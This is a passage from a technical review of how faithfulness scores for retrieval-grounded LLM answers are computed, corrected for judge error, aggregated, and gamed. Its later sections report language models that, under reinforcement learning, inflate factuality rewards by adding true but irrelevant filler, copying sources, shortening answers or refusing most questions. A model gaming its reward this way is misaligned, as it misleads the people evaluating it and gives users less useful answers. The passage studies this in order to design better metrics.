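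The third approach is to combine several judges, which helps when they make different mistakes. GauntletScore checks each claim with two decision models, then consults a frontier model unless both confidently accept the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On the full benchmark, it was 1.7 and 2.2 points more accurate than the two decision models used individually. On the smaller sample, it was 0.4 points more accurate than the frontier model, a difference that could be due to chance.

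Other panels also gave small and uneven gains. When o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used the FaithJudge prompt and had equal votes regardless of their accuracy, the majority verdict was 3.1 points better than o3-mini alone on RAGTruth summaries but 1.6 points worse on answers to questions.

Liu, Xue and colleagues avoided this with a cascade, in which the strongest decision model judges each item and passes it to the next model when its confidence is low. This gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on three of the five types of error they studied. They chose how many items to pass on using the same items they tested, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. A cascade also depends on a model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, and they found the models overconfident. To avoid such optimism about the gains, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*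 (2026) chose the confidence threshold on some claims and applied it to others. It passed uncertain claims from a decision model to a frontier model, which, according to Hobbs and Hinson, changed the cost more than the accuracy.

None of these panels corrects an error that all its members share. If every judge tends to accept a copied sentence with one altered number, a majority vote accepts it too. Godbole and Jia therefore advise benchmark developers to label claims ranging from close copies of the source to heavy paraphrases, and to check the judge separately at each level of word overlap.

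## Turning verdicts into one number

The final score is the number of accepted claims divided by the total. It depends on the judge's error rates, the number of claims in each answer, and how the program handles answers with no claims.

### How judge errors shrink differences

Let $r$ be the share of claims that the source really supports, $s$ the judge's true-positive rate and $t$ its true-negative rate. The judge accepts a claim either because the source supports it and the judge sees this, or because the source doesn't support it and the judge misses the problem. The expected score is therefore

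$$E[\text{score}] = rs + (1-r)(1-t)$$

Godbole and Jia measured rates of about $s = 0.68$ and $t = 0.53$ for GPT-4 Turbo on long answers to experts' questions. With this judge, a system whose true support rate is 0.90 has an expected score of 0.612 + 0.047 = 0.659, and a system at 0.80 has 0.544 + 0.094 = 0.638. A real difference of ten points shrinks to two. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$E[\text{score}] = (1-t) + r\,(s+t-1)$$

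Each measured difference equals the real difference multiplied by $s+t-1$, which is 0.21 here. This factor, called Youden's index or $J$, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best published average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact in late 2026 was 79.5%, and a judge that accurate still shrinks a real ten-point difference to about six points.

With the weak judge, a system that invented every claim would score 0.47 and a perfectly faithful one 0.68. The score also depends on the judge. With Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has $s = 0.53$ and $t = 0.67$ on the same answers, the system with a true faithfulness of 0.90 would score 0.51 instead of 0.66.

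### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for $r$ gives a correction:

$$r = \frac{\text{score} + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the true share of supported claims as $(p+t-1)/(s+t-1)$, where $p$ is the share of all claims the judge accepts, $s$ is the share of supported claims it accepts, and $t$ is the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With $s = 0.68$ and $t = 0.53$, a score of 0.659 becomes 0.189/0.21 = 0.90, which is the correct value. The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If $s+t = 1$, the judge accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often,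 and the formula divides by zero.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance variation. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 independent claims and gets 0.659. The 95% interval around this score is about ±3 points. After the correction it is ±14 points, even if the developer knows $s$ and $t$ exactly. In practice, people have to label some claims to estimate both rates, and this adds more uncertainty. With $n$ judged claims, and with $m_1$ supported and $m_0$ unsupported claims among the human-labelled ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

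$$\text{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat r)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0} + \hat r^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+t-1)^2}$$

where $p$ is the raw score. If people label 100 claims of each kind, the interval in the example grows to ±42 points and is useless.

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in a simulation with a better judge ($s = 0.9$, $t = 0.7$), 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, because it is centred on the wrong value and more data only narrows it.

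They also give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval less than ten points wide. The raw score there is 0.3, which with this judge implies that almost no answers are correct. Faithfulness scores are usually much higher, so the next table applies their formula to a true support rate of 0.9, for an interval of ±5 points. It assumes that people label a random sample of the system's claims, that the claims are independent, and that the judge can score as many further claims as needed.

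| Method | Claims that people must label |
|---|---|
| No judge: report the share that people accept | about 140 |
| Correct a judge with $s = 0.9$, $t = 0.7$ | about 440 |
| Correct a judge with $s = 0.68$, $t = 0.53$ | about 7,700 |

For a single system at this level, estimating the score from human labels alone takes fewer labels than correcting the judge's verdicts. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of claim would have to be right about 93% of the time for the correction to need fewer. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although one was on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore useful mainly when a developer can reuse the same labels for many systems.

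### When the error rates come from other data

Reusing a judge's measured error rates is safe only if the judge errs at the same rates on every system's claims. Suppose a developer takes GPT-4 Turbo's rates from the experts' questions and applies them to summaries of interviews, where its actual rates were $s = 0.96$ and $t = 0.41$. A system with a true support rate of 0.90 would have an expected raw score of 0.923, and the correction would turn this into 2.16, or 216% of claims supported. The developer would notice that this value is impossible, but a smaller mismatch would give a wrong value that looks plausible.

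Even a change of system within one dataset can make the correction inaccurate. Godbole and Jia estimated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's error rates on one system's RAGTruth answers and used them to correct its scores for the other five. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated error rate and the error rate from human labels.

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Corrected, average over all choices of labelled system | Corrected with labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo |
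|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 65.6 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 22.9 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 52.8 |

The correction helped on one part and made the other three worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst choice for calibration because it made the fewest errors, which left only a few unsupported claims for estimating $t$.

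*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying shared error rates to two models can reverse their comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from a public benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers right or wrong. The task tests factual correctness rather than faithfulness, but the arithmetic is the same. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

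| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared pair of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer larger, still with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly tied and the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Checking that the error rates look similar is therefore necessary but not sufficient to justify a shared correction.

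The prediction-powered estimate starts from the human labels instead of the judge. People label a sample of the system's own claims, and the method adjusts their result for how the judge's score on all the claims differs from its score on the sample:

$$\hat r = L + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $L$ is the share of the sample that people accept, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that prediction-powered methods have lower variance. Lee and colleagues object that these methods are biased when the labelled claims have a different support rate from the new ones, for example because the labelled claims came from an older system. The Rogan–Gladen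 correction still works in that case as long as $s$ and $t$ stay the same. In the biology comparison, the prediction-powered estimate had the correct sign, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

The RAGTruth and biology results make constant error rates seem the riskier assumption for faithfulness scores, so a developer who can afford labels should collect them for each system. Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is corrected, where the labels came from, the judge's $s$, $t$ and $J$ with intervals, and which sources of randomness the score's interval covers. If $J$ is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

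### Short answers and long answers

Even with a perfect judge, a score from a few claims is much noisier than a score from many. If each of a system's claims is independently supported with probability $r$, the score for an answer with $n$ claims has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. With $r = 0.9$, this is 0.17 for 3 claims and 0.07 for 20.

Flagging every answer that scores below a fixed threshold can make long answers look safer than short ones, even when each claim is equally likely to be unsupported. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and each claim independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported. A three-claim answer is flagged if it has one unsupported claim, which happens 27% of the time. A 20-claim answer is flagged only if it has at least five, which happens 4% of the time.

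A rule that every claim must pass has the opposite effect. A judge that accepts 95% of supported claims passes a fully faithful answer 77% of the time if it has 5 claims ($0.95^5$) and 36% of the time if it has 20. If the same judge catches half of the unsupported claims, it fails 64% of faithful 20-claim answers and 81% of those with one unsupported claim. Most of those 81% include a wrong verdict on a supported claim, so the rule barely separates long faithful answers from long unfaithful ones. Wrongly accepted claims add up too. For one of the six systems that summarised interviews, its worst case, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by 13 points and the share of unfaithful summaries by 30.

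### Claims that fail together

Claims in the same answer are rarely independent. If a system misreads which library a notice describes, most of its claims about that library will be wrong. When an answer has $n$ claims whose correctness has a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of its score is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the claims were independent. With $\rho = 0.2$, the standard deviation for 20 claims rises from 0.07 to 0.15. For 200 such answers, the 95% interval around the average is about ±2 points. Treating the 4,000 claims as independent would give less than ±1.

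One remedy is to resample whole answers, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does with scientific papers. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify whether two reviewers had made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The analysis drew 82 papers at random with replacement, took all the pairs from those papers, drew new values for the model's two error rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method also requires the error rates to be constant, here over 65,704 pairs.

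### Averages and weights

To score a system, a developer can average its answers' scores, as FActScore does, or pool the claims from all its answers and compute the fraction that are supported. These methods can rank systems differently. Suppose system A gives nine answers with two claims each, all supported, and one answer with 30 claims, of which 15 are supported. System B gives ten answers with five claims each, of which four are supported. Averaging gives A 0.95 and B 0.80, while pooling gives A about 0.69 and B 0.80.

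| System | Average over answers | Pooled claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average over answers describes what a visitor with one question can expect, and the pooled figure describes a randomly chosen claim. Either is defensible, but they rank the systems differently, so a report should name the one it uses. Reporting both would also show that system A has trouble with long answers.

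Each claim in an answer counts equally, but a visitor planning a Sunday trip to the library might give the claim about opening days a weight of 4 and the other two claims a weight of 1 each. The library answer would then score 5/6, or 0.83, if the judge accepts the claim about opening days, and 1/6, or 0.17, if it doesn't. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. Weights make the score more relevant to that visitor, but someone has to choose them for every question, and using a model to choose them adds another source of error.

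Trivial and repeated claims also count as much as any other claim in the score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored the results with VeriScore. The metric separately counted near-duplicates, such as two versions of "was a community leader", and accepted bare song titles as supported claims. One model's output disclaimed any knowledge of the garden designer Diego Suarez and then explained what garden designers do, and VeriScore counted those general statements as supported.

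When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These drops are upper limits, because two annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals. They measured factual precision, but a system given source documents can raise its score the same way, by restating background from the documents that nobody asked about.

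### Answers with nothing to divide by

If the extractor finds no claims, the score is 0/0 and the developer has to decide how to count the response. Amatya and colleagues trained a model that mostly gave one-word answers, from which VeriScore often extracted no claims. The model's precision on general instructions was 0.101 when the researchers counted answers with no extracted claims as zero and 0.781 when they left them out.

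Refusals raise the same problem. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions with an average score of 0.90 and declines the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | 0.72 |
| Leave them out | 0.90 |
| Count each as 1 | 0.92 |

A system that answers every question and scores 0.85 beats this one under the first convention and loses under the other two. FActScore excludes refusals, which can make a system that declines nearly everything look better. Amatya and colleagues tested a released model on 500 short questions. The model declined 93% of them, which raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, while its correct answers fell from nine to two.

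The extractor can also turn a refusal into a claim. From "The notice does not mention parking", it may extract a statement that the judge accepts, so this refusal scores 1.0, while a shorter one that yields no claims has no score. A refusal is correct only when the source lacks the answer, so no single scoring convention suits every refusal. Developers should report separate refusal rates for questions the source answers and questions it doesn't.

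### F1@K and the choice of K

Precision alone favours an answer that makes one safe claim. F1@K, a common remedy in research on factual precision, adds a reward for giving enough supported claims. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and a target number $K$,

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The library answer has $S = 2$ and $T = 3$. With $K = 5$ it scores 0.50, and an answer that gives only the founding date scores 0.33. With $K = 1$ the library answer scores 0.80 and the date-only answer scores 1.0, so the order reverses.

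Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims among the models they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with the medians of different groups of models. The untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.442 at $K = 5$ to 0.331 at $K = 29$, while the gap between it and the best trained model was never more than 0.03. The order of the models stayed much the same. But adding one more model to the comparison moved the median for biographies from 20 to 23, and the only gain over the untrained model that was not a side effect of one-word answers was no longer statistically significant.

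F1@K is a poor fit for grounded generation. It uses the same $K$ for a three-line notice and a forty-page report, and it penalises "40 seats" as a reply to a question about seats for having too few claims. It also counts claims regardless of whether the reader needed them.

### Asking for one-sentence answers

In their main faithfulness experiment, which compared 122 pipeline configurations, Levy and colleagues told the answering model to reply in one concise sentence. They say this makes scoring faster and, by producing fewer claims, reduces the "variance from claim decomposition".

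The instruction probably reduces variation between extractions, because a short sentence can be split in fewer ways. But it also leaves fewer claims to average over, which makes the score vary more. An answer with two claims can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score's standard deviation is 0.21 when $r = 0.9$. Levy and colleagues did not measure which effect is larger.

The prompt also affects the score itself, though their two tests of this gave conflicting results. In the first, the same pipelines answered the same questions with the one-sentence prompt and with a longer prompt that asked for a cited passage behind every claim. The longer answers scored 0.16 to 0.18 higher. In the second, three prompts differed only in the requested length. Concise answers averaged 0.82, neutral ones 0.86, and detailed ones, the longest, 0.64. The demand for citations may explain the difference, because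 it asks the model to stay close to the source as well as to write more.

Levy and colleagues then adjusted the second result for length, and the order reversed, with detailed answers scoring 0.82 and concise ones 0.71. They conclude that detailed answers contain more supported material for their length. This adjustment is hard to interpret because the prompt determined most of the length, so removing the effect of length also removes part of the prompt's effect.

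All 122 configurations used the one-sentence prompt, so comparisons among them are fair in that respect. But the comparisons don't show how faithful the same pipelines would be when writing the longer answers that users may want.

Levy and colleagues' comparison of their four main configurations has a more serious problem. The standard pipeline answered with the short prompt and scored 0.739, while a pipeline that checks its drafts answered with the long prompt and scored 0.911. They measured a prompt effect of 0.175 for the second pipeline. Subtracting it leaves 0.736, so the whole advantage could come from the prompt, although the subtraction is approximate because they measured the effect on a larger document collection. When they repeated their combined ranking of retrieval, faithfulness and speed with the prompts aligned, the standard pipeline still came first.

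### Crossing repeated extractions with repeated verdicts

A developer can measure variation instead of removing it by shortening the answers. Amatya and colleagues found that two scoring runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of the responses, so a second run of the whole pipeline will usually differ from the first. A developer can't tell from two complete runs whether the extractor or the judge caused a change. To separate the two, the developer can use a crossed design, which involves extracting claims from each answer several times, saving every list, and having the judge check every list several times.

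Suppose the second extraction from the library answer adds one trivial claim, the third adds two, and the judge rejects the Sunday claim in its second run.

| Claim list | Verdict run 1 | Verdict run 2 | Verdict run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 claims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 claims | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Differences along a row come from the judge, and differences down a column come from the extractor. One answer gives only a rough picture, so the developer needs such a grid for perhaps 50 answers. The score of answer $a$ with list $e$ and verdict run $v$ can then be written as

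$$Y_{aev} = \mu + \alpha_a + \varepsilon_{ae} + \nu_{aev}$$

where $\mu$ is the system's average, $\alpha_a$ is how far answer $a$ lies from it, $\varepsilon_{ae}$ is the effect of the extraction and $\nu_{aev}$ is the effect of the verdict run. This follows the model that Chew and colleagues use to separate difficult items from strict and tired annotators. The variance of scores within rows estimates $\sigma_\nu^2$. The variance between the row averages of one answer, minus $\sigma_\nu^2/V$, estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. With $A$ answers, $E$ extractions and $V$ verdict runs, the variance of the system's average score is

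$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{AE} + \frac{\sigma_\nu^2}{AEV}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 for answers, 0.08 for extractions and 0.05 for verdicts. With 200 answers and a single run, the standard error of the average is 1.3 points. Running three extractions per answer and three verdict runs per extraction lowers it only to 1.1 and takes nine times as many verdict runs, while doubling the number of answers lowers it to 0.9. Repetition helps more when scoring a single answer, where it cuts the error from extraction and verdicts from 9.4 points to 4.9. A developer who wants a system average should therefore use the grid on a small sample to estimate the three variances and spend the rest of the budget on more questions.

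Repeated runs of one extractor and one judge measure only the randomness in their outputs. To measure how much the score also depends on the choice of extractor and judge, the developer can use two or three extractor prompts and two or three judge models, and send every extractor's lists to every judge. A strict judge lowers the scores of all answers, so the uncertainty from the choice of judge doesn't shrink as the number of answers grows. If the averages from different judges have a standard deviation of five points, using two judges leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points even with a million answers.

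The developer can then compute an interval for the whole procedure by resampling complete answers, each with its full grid of scores. If the developer corrects the scores with human labels, each resampling round should also draw new values of $s$ and $t$ for each judge. To compare two systems, the developer should give both the same questions and calculate the difference separately for each pairing of extractor and judge. A judge's general strictness then largely cancels out, but a judge that scores one system's style more strictly still biases the comparison. Detecting that bias requires human labels for both systems.

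## Raising the score without improving the answer

Suppose an answer makes eight claims and the source supports six of them, so it scores 0.75. If the system adds eight claims that nobody would dispute, the source supports 14 of 16 and the score rises to 0.875. Both errors are still there, and the reader has twice as much to read. In general, adding $k$ supported claims to an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$ changes the score to

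$$\frac{S+k}{T+k}$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

A system that answers from supplied documents can raise its score by copying them. Suppose a visitor asks whether the Harrow Street library has parking, and the search returns the library's notice and a leaflet about bus routes, neither of which mentions parking. An answer that copies both documents word for word scores 1.0 without answering the question, even when the extractor and the judge make no mistakes.

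### Padding and repetition

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such tricks can raise factual precision. The researchers collected the names of 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages and wrote two kinds of bad biography by hand for five others. One kind contained only obvious facts. The other repeated easy facts in different words and listed several alternatives when the truth was uncertain. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model imitated these examples for the 1,024 people. The researchers then trained the same model, and the much weaker GPT-2, to write this way when given FActScore's ordinary biography request. The table gives the scores on 112 people held out for testing, with and without a filter that the paper proposes.

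| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the CORE filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 writing obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral writing real biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. In grounded generation, the supplied documents always give even a weak model something true to repeat.

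Padding can also hide errors. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and gave each supported claim a 50% chance of being rewritten as a false one. They then appended sentences from the uninformative and repetitive models. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but never when the filter was applied.

### The CORE filter

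The filter works between the extractor and the judge. An entailment model first compares every pair of claims, and if one claim entails another, the filter may keep only one of them. This removes repetitions. The filter also gives each claim a weight that increases with how surprising the claim is. For biographies, the user starts from a short list $H$ of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous". A second model estimates how probable a claim $c$ is given each statement $h$ in the list, and the weight is

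$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl(-\log P(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

Suppose the model is given only the fact that a man is famous, and assigns a probability of 0.02 to the claim that he was a film director and 0.005 to the claim that he was a British film director. The weights are 3.9 and 5.3. The second claim entails the first, so the filter keeps only the second. The claim that he is a person has a probability of about 1, so its weight is about 0. Subtracting a small constant from every weight makes this one negative, so the filter drops the claim.

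With $x_i = 1$ if the filter keeps claim $c_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, a program chooses the claims that solve

$$\max \sum_i w(c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ whenever } c_i \text{ entails } c_j \text{ or } c_j \text{ entails } c_i$$

At least a minimum share of the kept claims must also follow from the sentences they came from. The judge then checks only the kept claims. The filter also stops an answer from raising its score by asserting both outcomes. If an answer states that a coin landed heads and tails, the filter keeps the combined claim, which is more surprising than either part, and the answer scores 0% instead of 50%.

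The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, where the researchers used SAFE instead of FActScore, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Either these answers contained a lot of padding or the filter removed useful claims, and the study has no human labels to show which. The result depends on the entailment models and on the list of generic statements. Jiang and colleagues tested the filter only on texts written to fool the unfiltered metric, so a system trained against the filter might find other weaknesses.

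Irrelevant copying is a bigger problem for grounded generation. A copied claim about a bus route is surprising and doesn't repeat another claim, so it passes both of the filter's main tests. Only an additional relevance check would remove it, by setting a claim's weight to zero if its sentence doesn't address the question.

### When the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is a factuality score, training can unintentionally lead the model to pad its answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and continued with many correct facts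 about immigration law.

To find a better reward, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different combinations of three terms:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu B$$

The first term is close to factual precision as VeriScore measures it. The second rewards detail, for much the same reason as the recall part of F1@K. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no difference.

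| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points.

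The precision term itself somewhat rewards length because its denominator includes an added 1 to prevent division by zero. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while 30 out of 30 score 0.97. This may be why the number of supported claims rose even without the detail term. The relevance result also needs some caution, because the reward and the evaluation both used a language model's preference between two answers, though from different judges. Training therefore partly aimed at a higher win rate. No people checked the answers.

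### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tested whether gains from such training hold up outside the original experiments. They compared five methods, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. None of the five improved significantly on the starting model overall. The only exceptions were on long-answer tasks, where FAITH's gain came from its very short output, and FactGRPO's small gain in F1@K on biographies was significant only after irrelevant claims were removed. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

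The table gives VeriScore precision on 490 biographies, before and after a language model removed claims that didn't address the request.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
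| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Amatya and colleagues call true but irrelevant claims filler. They found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and showed that its reward rose with the number of filler claims, which they describe as reward hacking. The reward credits filler, but their figures don't show that training produced it. The untrained model lost 6.8 points when the irrelevant claims were removed, and FactGRPO lost 4.1. The other methods that wrote long biographies had filler in up to 46% of them. FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model only on general instructions, 15.3 points against 12.7. These losses are upper limits, because the filter also removed some relevant claims.

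The reproduction used about a tenth of the training steps that Chen and colleagues used, updated only a small set of added weights, and trained each method only once, so it doesn't refute the gains they reported. But it does show how easily a published gain can depend on its original setting. When the researchers retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters, they reproduced its factuality gain but not the finding that it is as helpful as ordinary training. A judge preferred its answers in 37.7% of comparisons, while the original paper reported 51.2%.

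### Training on supplied sources

These experiments all concern factual precision, where the model answers from memory. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was an entailment classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary. To stop the models from forgetting how to summarise, the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when a model's word probabilities move away from their starting values.

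Much of the improvement was real. The classifier accepted 64% of the largest model's summaries before this training and 95% after it. Human raters were much stricter but found a similar gain, judging 27% of summaries fully attributable to the article before and 57% after. They also found the new summaries more relevant and concise. But a developer relying on the classifier would have concluded that 5% of the new summaries were unfaithful, while raters found that 43% were not fully attributable.

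Part of the gain came from leaving things out, as the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words. In a version with a stronger KL penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier changed its verdict during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as that two people were under arrest on suspicion of manslaughter, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference ones. Padding would not have raised the score, because the classifier gave one verdict on the whole summary and an extra statement can only make entailment less likely. By contrast, a score based on the share of supported claims rewards both dropping doubtful claims and adding safe ones.

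Pham and colleagues tested the second kind of reward on long answers to questions, written from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a judge model accepted. It favours copying because a copied sentence is nearly always supported. If the judge accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of sentences the model wrote itself, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

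$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

According to human labels on RAGTruth answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences are unsupported. At these rates, a system that copies a quarter of its sentences would score 0.90 and one that copies three quarters would score 0.96, although both are equally reliable when they write their own sentences.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, first on this reward alone and then with either a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. The table gives results on ASQA's ambiguous questions. A sentence is "empty" if the judge accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the benchmark's short reference answers that appear in the response. All figures except length are percentages.

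| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The reward rose in all three cases, while the answers contained fewer of the facts that the questions asked for. Each penalty stopped the behaviour it targeted, but the model learned another way to raise the reward. With the copying penalty, it declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. These results are the most direct evidence that a faithfulness score can rise while grounded answers get worse. A quoted sentence can be exactly what a reader needs, but here copying made the answers less useful, with exact match falling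 from 45.5% to 27.6%.

### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues propose a reward that they call Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote most of it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. For a sentence $y_s$ written in response to a question $q$ with passages $P$,

$$r_s = \mathbb{I}\left[c(y_s) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \cdot \mathbb{I}\left[g(y_s, q) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \cdot \phi\bigl(g(y_s, P)\bigr)$$

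Here $c$ is the share of the sentence's words that fall in runs of five or more words that exactly match the passages, and $g$ is the judge's probability that a text supports the sentence. The function $\phi$ is 0 up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises to 1, and a sentence that the judge accepts with probability 0.75 earns about 0.58.

The method also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers to the same question. Ordinary training gives every sentence the reward of its whole answer, so a copied or empty sentence becomes more likely whenever it occurs in a high-scoring answer. Among the sentences in the researchers' samples whose probability ordinary training would have changed, 72% of the copied ones would have become more likely, almost the same as the 75.5% for supported sentences that the model had written itself.

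The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. Across these 20 combinations, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by a median of 46%. People who checked answers to 250 questions found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. They also preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

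Choosing a model by the ordinary faithfulness score would have led to the wrong choice. The score averaged 92.7 for training with the KL penalty and 90.6 for Authored-Sentence Credit, but two judge models that compared whole answers preferred those from Authored-Sentence Credit in about 56% of cases.

The new reward also has gaps. The copying test looks for matching words, so a close paraphrase passes. The formula doesn't check relevance, so a reworded but irrelevant sentence would earn full credit, although the judges' preferences don't suggest that the models did this. True statements in a misleading order would also pass. The trained models almost stopped refusing, even on questions that the passages didn't answer. On those questions, a judge preferred the original model's refusals.

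### Deliberate gaming and unintended drift

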